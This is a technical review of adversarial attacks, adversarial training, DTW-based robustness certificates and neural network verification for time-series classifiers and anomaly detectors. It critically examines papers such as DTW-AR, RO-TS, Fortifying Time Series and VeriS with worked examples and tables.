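{x′ : DTW(x, x′) ≤ δ} ⊃ {x′ : ‖x − x′‖₂² ≤ δ}.

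The ℓ2 distance appears squared because DTW here adds up squared differences. The proof uses the diagonal path, which is always available. The squared differences along it sum to the squared ℓ2 distance, so the DTW distance, which is the minimum over all paths, cannot be larger. Every signal in the ℓ2 ball is therefore also in the DTW ball. The delayed copy of x shows that the reverse is false.

The word "strictly" needs a condition that the theorem omits. If x is flat, no path has a smaller total than the diagonal, so the two balls are identical. They are also identical for very small budgets if no two neighbouring samples of x are equal. A path that leaves the diagonal must at some point match two neighbouring samples of x with a single sample of x′, which adds at least half the squared difference between those neighbours to the path's total. For x = (0, 1, 0), this is 0.5, so only the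 diagonal can stay within a budget below 0.5. Finely sampled recordings nearly always contain neighbours that are almost equal, so the exception rarely matters in practice.

The theorem implies that a proof covering a DTW ball also covers the ℓ2 ball with the same budget, so it is at least as strong as a noise certificate. A perfect search of the DTW ball would likewise find every failure in the ℓ2 ball, so it would succeed at least as often as a noise attack. A higher success rate is therefore not in itself evidence that a network has trouble with timing.

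### Searching along a fixed path

DTW-AR, an attack by Belkhouja and colleagues, starts from a signal and a wrong class chosen as the target, then changes the samples by gradient descent to reduce a loss with two parts. The first part falls as the network's score for the target class rises above its scores for the other classes, and stops falling once the lead reaches 5 points. After that, the search mainly reduces the second part, which measures the distance from the original signal.

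Using DTW itself for the second part, or soft-DTW, which has a usable gradient, would require the software to fill in a new table at every step, because the best alignment changes with the signal. Heartbeat, one of the datasets in the study, has recordings of 405 samples, so each table has 164,025 cells, and each cell compares 61 channels. Attacks of this type commonly need about 1,000 steps, and DTW-AR takes up to 5,000. A search that follows the best alignment also tends to end at a single adversarial example, whereas training benefits from many different ones.

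DTW-AR instead picks one alignment path P at random and keeps it throughout the search. The distance along that path is

dist_P(x, x′) = Σ d(xᵢ, x′ⱼ), summed over the pairs (i, j) on P.

For the Heartbeat dataset, a path has at most 809 pairs. DTW is the minimum distance over all paths, so dist_P, the distance along a given path P, is never smaller than DTW. If the attacker keeps dist_P within the budget, the signal must therefore be inside the DTW ball. Different random paths usually produce different signals. On five datasets, at least 96% of the signals that the attack produced from different paths were more than 0.1 in DTW distance from all the others.

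Belkhouja and colleagues also state a theorem that minimising the distance along a random path is equivalent to minimising DTW, and that the two distances agree for the resulting signal. This is not true in general. Take x = (0, 1, 2) and a path that matches all three of its samples with the first sample of x′, and then its last sample with the other two samples of x′. The signal closest to x along this path is x′ = (1, 2, 2), at a distance of 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, but the DTW distance between the two signals is only 1. In the researchers' experiment on heart recordings, the best DTW path did move towards the chosen path as the search went on. The attack only requires that the distance along the chosen path is at least the DTW distance, which is true for every path.

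### A loss that favours large changes

The full distance part of the loss has two terms:

α₁ · dist_P(x, x′) − α₂ · dist_diag(x, x′).

The first term keeps the new signal close to the original along the random path. The second term rewards distance along the diagonal, which pushes the search out of the ℓ2 ball and towards signals that noise attacks would not find. Belkhouja and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for their attacks.

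With equal weights, the loss barely penalizes some changes in value. Suppose the path matches a new sample to an original value of 3, while the original value at the new sample's own position is 1. With plain absolute differences, copying the 3 gives 0.5 · 0 − 0.5 · 2 = −1. Setting the sample to 10 gives 0.5 · 7 − 0.5 · 9, which is also −1. The loss is therefore the same for a faithful delay and for a spike more than three times as high. This applies only to samples with a single match on the path, because further matches increase the penalty for overshooting.

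The published algorithm also takes no DTW budget. It runs for a set number of steps and keeps the signal with the lowest distance loss. Its success rates are therefore not tied to a stated budget, unlike those of a standard noise test.

Some random paths match a few samples of one signal with most of the other. Belkhouja and colleagues show an example in which such a path produced a signal that no longer resembled the original. They therefore exclude paths through the two corners of the table that are furthest from the diagonal. This restriction is similar to the band that Sakoe and Chiba used to limit displacement, but looser.

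### Success rates

When the attack had access to a convolutional network trained on ordinary data, it succeeded on every recording and for every target class. Belkhouja and colleagues then tried it on other networks without giving it access to them. The table shows how often a recurrent network and a transformer chose the attacker's target class, after ordinary training and after training on examples from projected gradient descent, a standard noise attack.

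| Dataset | Recurrent, ordinary | Recurrent, noise-trained | Transformer, ordinary | Transformer, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Epilepsy | 89% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| ERing | 98% | 91% | 73% | 69% |
| Heartbeat | 65% | 55% | 91% | 85% |
| RacketSports | 91% | 85% | 73% | 66% |

Training on noise reduced the attack's success by at most 20 percentage points, and in one case not at all. The AtrialFibrillation figures are nearly meaningless, because the two networks classified only 26% and 22% of the unaltered recordings correctly, which is worse than guessing among the three classes. On some other datasets in the same public archive, the attack succeeded less than half the time, though noise attacks did no better there.

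Many of the noise-trained networks' failures may have occurred simply because the altered series were far from the originals. Belkhouja and colleagues kept the training noise below 1, and removing the loss term that rewards large ℓ2 distances made the attack less successful against these networks.

When a signal has several channels, the attack by default uses the same path for all of them, as a shared warp would. Aligning each channel separately allows many more signals but made little difference to the success rates.

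### Training on the attacks

Belkhouja and colleagues also used DTW-AR signals as extra training data, labelled with their original classes. They trained other networks on random warps from an existing augmentation method, which deletes randomly chosen samples and resamples the rest to the original length. The table gives the percentage accuracy of both sets of networks on three kinds of test signal.

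| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Random warps | DTW-AR signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | random warps | 42 | 42 | 29 |
| AtrialFibrillation | DTW-AR | 42 | 38 | 82 |
| Epilepsy | random warps | 90 | 90 | 26 |
| Epilepsy | DTW-AR | 98 | 93 | 96 |
| ERing | random warps | 90 | 89 | 43 |
| ERing | DTW-AR | 96 | 90 | 99 |
| Heartbeat | random warps | 70 | 68 | 20 |
| Heartbeat | DTW-AR | 75 | 72 | 96 |
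| RacketSports | random warps | 86 | 83 | 52 |
| RacketSports | DTW-AR | 86 | 80 | 92 |

The networks trained on random warps lost at most 3 points when tested on such warps, but did very badly on DTW-AR signals. Either the attack finds unusually harmful changes in timing, or its changes in value cause most of the loss. Testing the timing part of each signal separately would show which, but the study did not do this.

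On every dataset, the networks trained on DTW-AR signals lost more accuracy under random warps (3 to 6 points) than the others did. On three of the five, they were still more accurate on warped signals because they were more accurate on unaltered ones. Training inside a DTW ball therefore does not replace training on warps if the aim is to make a network insensitive to timing.

In the last column, the networks trained on DTW-AR signals were more accurate on attacked signals than on unaltered ones for four datasets, and almost twice as accurate for AtrialFibrillation. This is suspicious because an attack should make a signal harder to classify. The networks probably learned to recognise traces of the attack itself. Heartbeat has only two classes, so a signal that the attack pushed towards "abnormal" must have started as "normal", and a network that detects the push can identify the correct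 class.

This would be possible if the test signals came from attacks on the original network, as they did in a closely related experiment in the same study. A stricter test would attack each network again after training. Without that test, the high figures show only that the networks resist old attacks.

The extra training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered signals. Accuracy on the Heartbeat recordings rose from 70% to 75%, whereas each noise-based method reduced accuracy on at least one dataset. Networks trained on DTW-AR signals also resisted soft-DTW attacks, but networks trained on soft-DTW attacks remained vulnerable to DTW-AR.

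### Training with all alignments at once

*Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) combines the attack and the training in one procedure, RO-TS. The procedure keeps a perturbation for each training signal and alternates between adjusting the perturbations to increase the network's error and adjusting the network's weights to reduce it. A penalty on distance, rather than a fixed limit, keeps the perturbations small.

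The distance, D, comes from the global alignment kernel, which adds up contributions from all alignment paths, as soft-DTW does, with ν as the smoothing parameter. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that D is at most ν log N below the DTW cost, where N is the number of paths. For two series of 100 samples, log N is about 172, so ν has to be very small for D to be close to the DTW cost.

Computing D exactly requires filling a full table at each step. RO-TS instead estimates the sum from a few random paths and keeps a running average of the estimates, so the work per step grows only linearly with the length of the series. The estimation error shrinks as training converges, but the proof assumes a well-behaved loss, which deep networks may not have. The experiments reportedly used 15% of all alignments, but this cannot be meant literally, because even the 61-sample series in one dataset have about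 10⁴⁵ alignments.

On most of the datasets, networks trained with RO-TS were more accurate under noise than networks trained on two standard noise attacks. Replacing the kernel distance with the ℓ2 distance made the results clearly worse on three datasets, including a set of heart recordings, and about the same on two others. These results suggest that a distance that allows for timing is useful in training even when the aim is to resist noise. Every test used Gaussian noise or a noise attack, so the results don't show whether the networks resist warps.

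### Proof by adding noise

*Fortifying Time Series* presents the first certificate for a DTW ball. The certificate covers anomaly detectors, which score each window of a recording and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An attacker may try to hide a real anomaly or cause a false alarm.

The method builds on randomized smoothing, a standard way to obtain ℓ2 certificates. The software makes many copies of the window, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample, and runs the detector on each copy. The smoothed detector outputs the median score. The software can remove some of the noise from each copy before scoring it, because the proof holds for any detector, including one that denoises its input.

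Smoothing gives a guarantee because a small shift of the window can change the mix of noisy copies only so much. If the window moves by one standard deviation in any direction, an outcome that occurred in 16% of the noisy copies can occur in at most 50% of them afterwards. So if at least 84% of the copies score below the alarm threshold, the median score will stay below it for every signal within an ℓ2 distance of σ. In general, if a share q of the copies stays below the threshold, the certified radius is

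r = σ · Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations below which a share q of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and q = 97.7%, r is about 1.

The software can only estimate q from a sample. *Fortifying Time Series* uses 1,000 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% chance of error in each bound. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, up to 0.69% of all possible copies could disagree at that confidence level. This limits r to 2.46σ, or 1.23 at the default σ of 0.5.

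### From an ℓ2 radius to a DTW radius

The second step uses the Keogh bound, which is never larger than the DTW distance. Suppose every signal outside the certified ℓ2 ball has a Keogh bound of at least some number. Its DTW distance from the original is then at least that number too. Any signal with a smaller DTW distance must therefore lie inside the ℓ2 ball, where the answer cannot change. The best DTW radius that this argument can give is

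inf { Keogh bound of x′ : ‖x − x′‖₂ > r },

the lowest Keogh bound of any signal outside the ℓ2 ball. Here both distances include the square root.

The Keogh bound is zero for every signal that stays inside the envelope around x for a band of w samples. Let Δᵢ be the greatest distance that sample i can move from xᵢ without leaving the envelope, and let

R = √(Σ Δᵢ²)

be the ℓ2 size of all these widths together. If r is less than R, some signal lies outside the ℓ2 ball but inside the envelope. Its Keogh bound is zero, so the DTW radius is zero. The certificate can therefore be positive only if r exceeds R.

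This condition limits what the certificate can add for warps. A warp that displaces samples by at most w positions replaces each value with one from the same part of the envelope. This changes the value of sample i by at most Δᵢ, and so moves the whole signal by at most R. If r exceeds R, every pure warp within the band is already inside the ℓ2 ball. So are all the other signals that the DTW certificate covers, because the argument works by showing that they lie in that ball. The certificate therefore restates part of an existing guarantee in terms of DTW and covers no new signals.

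The ℓ2 certificate can cover warps even when the DTW radius is zero. For x = (0, 1, 0) and w = 1, each sample can move by 1 inside the envelope, so R = √3 ≈ 1.73. But a warp that keeps the samples in order cannot move all three at once, and can change the signal by at most √2 ≈ 1.41. If r = 1.5, the DTW certificate covers nothing, but the ℓ2 certificate covers every whole-sample warp in the band. For a longer signal, a tester can compute the largest change with a table like DTW's, keeping the maximum instead of the minimum.

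The condition is also hard to meet. For a 50-sample window containing one cycle of a sine wave with amplitude 1, R is about 2.8 with the default band of w = 4, but r cannot exceed 1.23 at the default settings. The DTW radius is therefore zero, however stable the detector is. Positive radii are possible only for windows in which the signal changes little over four samples. Each additional channel also increases R by adding its own widths. *Fortifying Time Series* reports weaker results on datasets with many channels, as expected from this formula.

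### An error in the published radius

When r exceeds R, *Fortifying Time Series* gives the DTW radius as

√(M² + r² − R²) − M,

where M is the largest of the widths Δᵢ. This does not match the paper's own definition of the radius as the lowest Keogh bound outside the ℓ2 ball. The proof in the appendix moves every sample to the edge of the envelope and then pushes a single sample, the one with the largest width, beyond it until the signal reaches distance r. That is the cheapest way to leave the ℓ2 ball by pushing one sample, but spreading the push over all the samples in proportion to their widths is cheaper.

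The correct value for the lowest Keogh bound is r − R, which follows from the triangle inequality. A signal's total movement is at most R, the size of the envelope widths, plus the size of whatever extends beyond the envelope. A signal that moves further than r must therefore extend beyond the envelope by more than r − R, and a proportional push can come arbitrarily close to this limit.

Suppose there are 100 samples, each with a width of 0.1, and r = 2. Then R = 1 and M = 0.1. The published formula gives a radius of about 1.63, but the correct value is 1. Moving every sample by 0.2 moves the signal an ℓ2 distance of 2 but leaves each sample only 0.1 outside the envelope, so the Keogh bound is √(100 · 0.01) = 1.

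The Keogh bound is only a lower bound, but the true DTW distance of such a signal is not always large enough to support the published figure either. For example, let x alternate between 0 and 0.1 for 100 samples, with w = 1, which gives exactly these widths. Let x′ alternate between 0.2 and −0.1. Each sample has moved by 0.2, so the ℓ2 distance is 2. Aligning the two signals one sample apart leaves differences of 0.1 along the path and 0.2 at each end, for a DTW distance of about 1.03.

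Suppose a detector's score rises steadily in the direction from x to x′ and crosses the alarm threshold just beyond distance 2. Smoothing correctly certifies the detector up to r = 2, and a signal slightly beyond x′ causes a false alarm. The published formula would guarantee that no signal within a DTW distance of 1.63 could cause one.

The error changes the size of the radius but not which windows receive a positive one, because both formulas are positive exactly when r exceeds R. The published formula overstates the radius most when r is only slightly above R, by a factor that approaches R/M. For windows of 50 samples, this factor can be as high as √50, or about 7. If the experiments used the published formula, some of the reported radii could be several times too large.

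### Certified shares and radii

*Fortifying Time Series* tests three anomaly detectors on eight datasets, including telemetry from a Mars rover and records from servers. The table shows five of the 24 combinations. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies the detector finds, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Dataset and detector | Windows with a positive radius | Mean radius | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing |
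|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS-TS-WATER, DeepSVDDTS | 99.46% | 0.189 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| UCR-1, DeepSVDDTS | 74.89% | 0.351 | 0.813 | 0.984 |
| SMAP, COUTA | 51.06% | 0.037 | 0.794 | 0.961 |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN, TimesNet | 10.56% | 0.013 | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD, COUTA | 99.86% | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.003 |

The first and last rows of the table have the highest certified shares, but the detector in the last row is useless after smoothing. A certificate proves only that an answer is stable, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be certified on every window, including those with anomalies.

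The mean radii range from 0.011 to 0.351, with the largest on UCR-1, which has a single channel. If its samples had a standard deviation of 1, a typical window would have an ℓ2 norm of about 7, so even this radius would be about 5% of the window's norm, before correcting the formula.

A wider band or a longer window allows more warping, but it also raises R and so lowers the certified share. On the server data with 50 samples per window, the share fell from 82.75% at w = 2 to 71.05% at w = 10. With 200 samples per window, it was 33.33% at w = 10.

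Raising the noise level σ from 0.1 to 2 increased the certified share on the server data from 52.42% to 94.66%. But F1 peaked at 0.673 with σ = 1 and fell to 0.315 at σ = 2, because the noise hid the anomalies.

Some of the reported radii are too large for the stated settings. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, no radius can exceed 1.23 under either formula, yet the highest radii for DeepSVDDTS on three datasets are between 2.24 and 2.35. Radii that large would require millions of noisy copies. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.246, but the highest radius on one dataset is 0.473. Either those experiments used other settings or the software calculates the radii incorrectly.

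### Detection under attack

A separate experiment attacks the COUTA detector using the method of Belkhouja and colleagues with a DTW budget of 1.0. The table gives F1 scores for the detector with no defence, with a standard ℓ2 smoothing defence, and with the DTW-certified defence.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | ℓ2 defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
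| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW defence had the highest score under attack on all four datasets, and on UCR-1 it beat the ℓ2 defence by 0.187. The certificate does not explain these results, because it guarantees nothing against an attack that uses its full budget of 1.0. The highest certified radius for COUTA on these datasets was 0.534 at the default noise level.

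DTW also plays no part in the defended detector's decisions. The detector compares the median score with the threshold, and the software uses the envelope only afterwards, to calculate a radius. The same detector with an ordinary ℓ2 certificate would therefore give the same answers. The detector's advantage over the ℓ2 defence must come from other differences, such as taking the median instead of the mean or removing noise before scoring.

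Some of the differences may also be due to chance. On MSL, the DTW defence scored 0.784 under attack but 0.706 in the main results without an attack. An attack should not improve detection, so scores on this dataset probably vary between runs by nearly as much as the 0.112 gap between the two defences. The scores are also point-adjusted, so a detector gets credit for a whole anomalous stretch if it flags a single moment in it. This makes F1 a lenient measure, especially when anomalies are long.

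## Proving robustness to a chosen family of warps

The DTW certificate in *Fortifying Time Series* is based on adding noise to the signal's values, and it covers only warps that an ordinary noise certificate also covers. A tester can instead choose a family of warps with one adjustable number, such as a single sinusoidal pattern at every strength up to some limit, and try to prove that no warp in the family changes the network's answer. Such a proof covers far fewer signals than a DTW ball, but all of them differ from the original only in timing. Existing software designed to prove robustness to noise can also produce these proofs.

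### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and the label that all of them should receive. It either proves that every input in the set gets that label, finds an input that does not (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Quantum Optimization* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between speed and completeness. Fast methods are sound, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but incomplete, meaning that they fail to prove some true statements. Methods that compute a network's possible outputs exactly are both sound and complete, but too slow for large or deep networks.

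The fast methods work with bounds. Suppose a network keeps its answer as long as

ReLU(z − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − z) < 0.6,

where ReLU, a very common nonlinear function in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. If z can be anything from 0 to 1, each term lies between 0 and 0.5. Adding the two upper bounds gives 1, which proves nothing. In fact the terms can never both be 0.5, but separate bounds do not record this.

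Splitting the range at z = 0.5 solves this. In the lower half, the first term is zero and the second is at most 0.5. In the upper half, it is the other way round. The sum therefore never exceeds 0.5, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound. A verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a neuron's output is zero or positive. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but with 4,000 inputs, halving each range once would create 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ cases.

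### Why independent intervals fit warps badly

Most verifiers, such as MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, require a separate lower and upper bound for each input. This format suits noise tests because an ℓ∞ ball is a set of such intervals. It also makes the first layer easy to bound. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, the software uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight.

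A warp moves all the samples together. The half-sample warp of [0, 2, 4, 0] gave the signals

[0, 2 + z, 4 − 2z, 0], with z from 0 to 1.

The second sample ranges from 2 to 3 and the third from 2 to 4. When the second is at its highest, the third is at its lowest. A box of intervals does not capture this relationship, so it also contains [0, 3, 4, 0] and [0, 2, 2, 0], which no value of z produces.

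Suppose a classifier outputs "active" whenever the samples add up to more than 4.5. The warped signals add up to 6 − z, which is at least 5, so the classifier is robust to the whole family. But [0, 2, 2, 0] adds up to only 4, so a verifier that searches the box will wrongly report it as a counterexample.

Each sample changes continuously with z, so it takes every value in its interval at some z. The box therefore contains exactly the signals that can be made by choosing z separately for each sample. In the spurious counterexample, z is 0 for the second sample and 1 for the third. The resulting signal is also a warp of the original, but not one in the family. In a long recording, nearly all the signals in the box look as if their timestamps had independent errors, and if the displacements exceed one sample, many have events out of order.

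The box can also contain signals from other classes. For example, if a family delays a 50-hertz hum by anything from 0 to 10 milliseconds, each sample is zero at some delay. The box therefore contains silence, even though every delayed hum is as loud as the original.

Intervals are a convention that some verifiers don't require. The exact verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) accepts any set of inputs that is a union of polytopes (shapes with flat sides). This includes the family above, which is a line segment from [0, 2, 4, 0] to [0, 3, 2, 0]. With larger displacements, the family becomes a chain of segments, because the path bends each time a reading position passes a stored sample. If 4,000 samples move by 50 positions on average, the chain can have about 200,000 segments, far too many to verify one by one.

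### Placing the warp inside the network

VeriS keeps the interval format, but the verifier takes an interval only for the single number z, instead of one for each of thousands of samples. Hai Duong, Thanh Le, Lam Nguyen and ThanhVu Nguyen presented it in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* at FSE, a software engineering conference in Montreal, in July 2026. They added a second network that takes z as its only input and passes the warped signal to the classifier.

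The tester chooses a displacement pattern c, with one number c(i) for each output sample i. The added network works in four steps:

1. It multiplies the pattern by z and adds i, which gives the reading position i + z·c(i).
2. It subtracts the position j of every stored sample, which gives the distance k from the reading position to that sample.
3. It converts each distance into an interpolation weight, max(0, 1 − |k|).
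4. It multiplies each weight by the stored value x(j) and adds up the results.

At z = 0.6, the reading position for the example's second sample is 2.3. Its distances from the four stored samples are 1.3, 0.3, −0.7 and −1.7, so the weights are 0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The output is 0.7 · 2 + 0.3 · 4 = 2.6, which agrees with 2 + z. The last step uses the stored values as fixed weights, so each recording needs its own version of the added network.

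In this form, the two verifiers that the researchers tried could not solve a single warp problem. Two changes to the added network made the problems solvable. The first merges the multiplication and addition of step 1 into one standard layer. The second removes the absolute value in step 3, which the verifiers approximate poorly, by using

|k| = ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k).

The two sides are equal for every k, so the change does not affect the warp. The change helps because developers have worked much more on bounding ReLUs than on bounding absolute values. The poor approximation is also more harmful here than it would be later in the network, because every following layer enlarges the error.

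The added network needs three ReLUs for each pair of an output sample and a stored sample. A recording of 4,000 samples has 16 million such pairs, which gives 48 million neurons, the figure the researchers report for their speech networks. They also tested filters, which need only one extra layer, and those networks have about 41,000 neurons.

Most of the 48 million neurons are probably unnecessary. If no sample moves by more than 100 positions, only about 100 of the 4,000 weights for each output sample can be nonzero. Leaving out the rest would shrink the added network about fortyfold and might let the verifiers solve more problems in the same time.

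### Results for speech and heart recordings

The researchers trained convolutional networks to recognise spoken commands about a second long, stored as 4,000 samples, and to assign heart recordings of 2,714 samples to one of four rhythm classes. They warped the recordings with linear, sinusoidal and Gaussian patterns, and let z range from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Each problem combined one network, one recording, one pattern and one range of z, and the verifier had 60 seconds to solve it.

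With NeuralSAT, which came second in the verification competitions of 2024 and 2025, VeriS solved 947 of the 1,944 warp problems. It proved the network robust in all 947 and found no counterexample. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Pattern | z up to 0.1 | z up to 0.2 | z up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | linear | 93% | 34% | 15% |
| Spoken commands | sinusoidal | 67% | 13% | 0% |
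| Spoken commands | Gaussian | 74% | 19% | 1% |
| Heart recordings | linear | 89% | 82% | 69% |
| Heart recordings | sinusoidal | 76% | 61% | 24% |
| Heart recordings | Gaussian | 85% | 68% | 36% |

Between the lowest and highest strengths, the number of solved problems fell from 281 to 19 of 360 for speech, and from 240 to 124 of 288 for heart recordings. The researchers attribute the steeper drop for speech to its longer recordings, which raise the number of neurons from 22 million to 48 million. They also explain that the linear pattern changes the signals less than the other two, so its better results are weak evidence that networks tolerate a steady change of speed better than an uneven one.

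The results also depended on the verifier. NeuralSAT solved 61% of the problems with the linear pattern. α,β-CROWN, which usually wins the competition, solved 47% when it split the input range and 41% when it split on neurons. Splitting the input has an advantage here because z is the only input.

### Why the filters produced counterexamples

The researchers also tested filters, including echoes and filters that weaken high or low frequencies. Here z blends the original signal with the filtered one, so the family is a single straight line, which is much easier to verify. VeriS solved 3,342 of 3,564 filter problems, which included some on images, and found counterexamples in 760.

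The next table compares filters and warps on the speech and heart networks, at the lowest and highest strengths.

| Networks | Change | z up to | Proved robust | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | filter | 0.1 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | warp | 0.1 | 281 | 0 | 79 |
| Heart | filter | 0.1 | 248 | 5 | 35 |
| Heart | warp | 0.1 | 240 | 0 | 48 |
| Speech | filter | 1.0 | 296 | 45 | 19 |
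| Speech | warp | 0.3 | 19 | 0 | 341 |
| Heart | filter | 1.0 | 77 | 174 | 37 |
| Heart | warp | 0.3 | 124 | 0 | 164 |

The researchers take the absence of counterexamples as a sign that their warps preserve the structure of the signals, but the evidence is weak. They tested filters at up to full strength but warps only up to 0.3. At 0.1, the only limit used for both, the filters produced just five counterexamples in 648 problems, so the results for filters and warps barely differed. Even this comparison is uncertain, because a tenth of an echo and a tenth of a displacement pattern are not equal amounts of change. In addition, 997 warp problems remain unsolved, and any of them may have a counterexample.

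VeriS proved robustness in 3,529 of the 5,508 problems, or 64%. The 78% that the paper's abstract describes as successfully verified also includes the 760 problems in which the network failed.

One experiment compared VeriS with interval boxes on the filter problems only. With boxes, the verifier proved nothing and reported counterexamples in all but 18 problems. With VeriS, it proved 2,582 of the same problems, so any counterexamples it had reported for those problems with boxes must have been spurious. The researchers acknowledge that their boxes may not have been the tightest possible. Tighter boxes might have allowed some proofs but would still have lost the connections between samples.

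### What each proof covers

A VeriS proof concerns one recording and one displacement pattern, which together define a single curve in a space with 4,000 dimensions. The proof covers every value of z in the range, including those that a random test would probably miss, but it does not cover a pattern with a different number of cycles or the same pattern starting a little later.

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), by the same four researchers, shows how much a narrow family can leave out. It compares fixed motion-blur patterns for images with a larger set that combines blur and independent noise. The verifier proved 156 to 185 problems for the fixed patterns, depending on the blur angle, but only 53 to 126 for the larger set. A larger set can never be easier to satisfy, so some drop was inevitable. The size of the drop suggests that many networks with a proof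 for one pattern fail on something close to it. No one has yet made this comparison for warps.

The strengths are also hard to translate into physical terms, because the paper does not give the formulas or amplitudes of its three patterns. A limit of z = 0.1 could mean a displacement of one millisecond or of fifty, so a reader cannot compare the proven limits with the timing variation in human speech.

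A proof also does not show that the network's answer is correct. VeriS checks that the warped recording gets the same label as the unwarped one, whether or not that label is right, and the paper does not report the networks' accuracy. Because the heart recordings are classified by rhythm, a warp can change the correct label, and a proof would then show that the network does not respond to a real symptom.

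Because z is a single number, a tester could check the unsolved problems with little compute by running the classifier at 10,000 evenly spaced values of z. This would reveal any failure that covers more than a ten-thousandth of the range. The paper does not report such a check. Noise certificates can turn the check into a proof. Suppose the signal is a sine wave of height 1 and the network is proven robust within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around each of several warped copies. Each ball covers displacements of up to 1.6% of a cycle either way from its centre, so sixteen balls spaced evenly along the family would cover displacements of up to half a cycle. This works only if the network is that robust to noise at every centre, which many networks are not.

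### Whether events stay in order

The paper's definition of a warp allows events to change order, and they do so in its main example at higher strengths. With the displacements [0.2, −1.3, 0.4, −1.2], the third and fourth reading positions are 3 + 0.4z and 4 − 1.2z, which meet at z = 0.625. Above that, the fourth sample comes from an earlier moment than the third. The two verifiers proved the example robust for all z up to 1, so more than a third of the proven range covers signals with events out of order.

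The printed example also contains a mistake. At full strength (z = 1), the second reading position is 0.7, and the paper correctly lists the resulting value as 0.7. But the printed network outputs 1 + |1 − 1.3z|, which is 1.3 at z = 1 and matches the correct value only up to about z = 0.77. The general formula is correct, so the mistake need not affect the benchmark.

The benchmark patterns probably keep events in order, but this cannot be confirmed without their amplitudes. If a pattern's displacement falls by at most D samples from one position to the next, events stay in order for every z up to 1/D. At z = 0.3, the full-strength displacement can therefore fall by up to 3.3 samples per step. A sinusoidal pattern with one cycle across 4,000 samples meets this condition if its full-strength amplitude is at most about 2,100 samples, which is over half the recording. With ten cycles, the limit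 is about 210 samples, which a tester could more easily exceed by accident.

A proof is still valid if some warps put events out of order, because it simply covers some extra signals. But including those warps can make the problem harder to solve, and any counterexample with events out of order would be irrelevant. Testers can avoid both problems by calculating 1/D and using it as the upper limit.

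### Tighter bounds from image verification

Researchers who verify image classifiers have faced the same difficulty with rotation, scaling and similar changes. Each pixel of a rotated image is an interpolated value that depends on the angle, just as each sample of a warped signal depends on z. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of bounding such values.

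The second sample of [0, 2, 4, 0] illustrates all three. As its displacement grows from 0 to 1.5, the reading passes over the peak, and the value rises from 2 to 4 and falls back to 2. An interval allows any value from 2 to 4 at every displacement, a region of area 1.5 × 2 = 3. A sloping upper bound can follow the rising side of the peak but keeps rising beyond it, which reduces the area to 2.25. Two sloping lines that meet at the peak follow both sides exactly and reduce the area to 1.5. Sloping bounds also preserve some of the connection between samples, because the bounds for every sample depend on the same displacement strength.

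To find such lines, Batten and colleagues compute each pixel's value at randomly chosen settings of the transformation and fit the lines to those values. The true curve might still cross the lines between the sampled settings. They therefore run a second search, which uses a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change to find an upper bound on how far the curve could go past the lines, and they move the lines outwards by that amount.

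They tested the method on 50 images of handwritten digits with a time limit of 30 minutes per image. For a convolutional network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the verifier proved robustness for 20% of the images with single lines and 48% with pairs of lines. For shifts, the share rose from 0% with single lines to 32% with pairs. The better bounds also saved time overall because the verifier needed less splitting.

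Batten and colleagues mention that an earlier group placed image transformations in front of a classifier as extra layers, and that standard verifiers then produced looser bounds. VeriS uses the same basic construction for warps and may have the same weakness. Its added network represents the warp exactly, but the verifier approximates the ReLUs inside it. Sloping bounds computed directly from the warp would avoid those 48 million neurons, but would need a verifier that accepts them. Nobody seems to have tried such bounds on time series.

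### The cost of more parameters

A more realistic family needs several adjustable numbers, for example one for each sound in a word. Splitting their ranges quickly takes a lot of computation. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) examines images that may vary in rotation, contrast and brightness at once. Dividing each range into four parts gives 64 verification problems per image, and dividing each into ten gives 1,000. For a warp with 16 separately adjustable segments, dividing each range into just two parts would give 65,536 problems.

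The VeriS researchers considered using several numbers to control different parts of a pattern, but warn that this could break constraints within the pattern and produce spurious counterexamples. For warps, the main constraint is that events stay in order. One way to guarantee this is to let the numbers set the local speeds, which must be positive, and add up the speeds to get the reading positions. The added network can do this with one more layer of sums, provided that the speeds always have the right total or the endpoint can move.

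### Verified noise on time series

Most work on verifying time-series networks still concerns noise. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, studied networks that estimate the charge of a battery or the remaining life of a jet engine. Their method accepts series of any length, but it does not cover warping, because each noisy copy has the same length and timing as its original.

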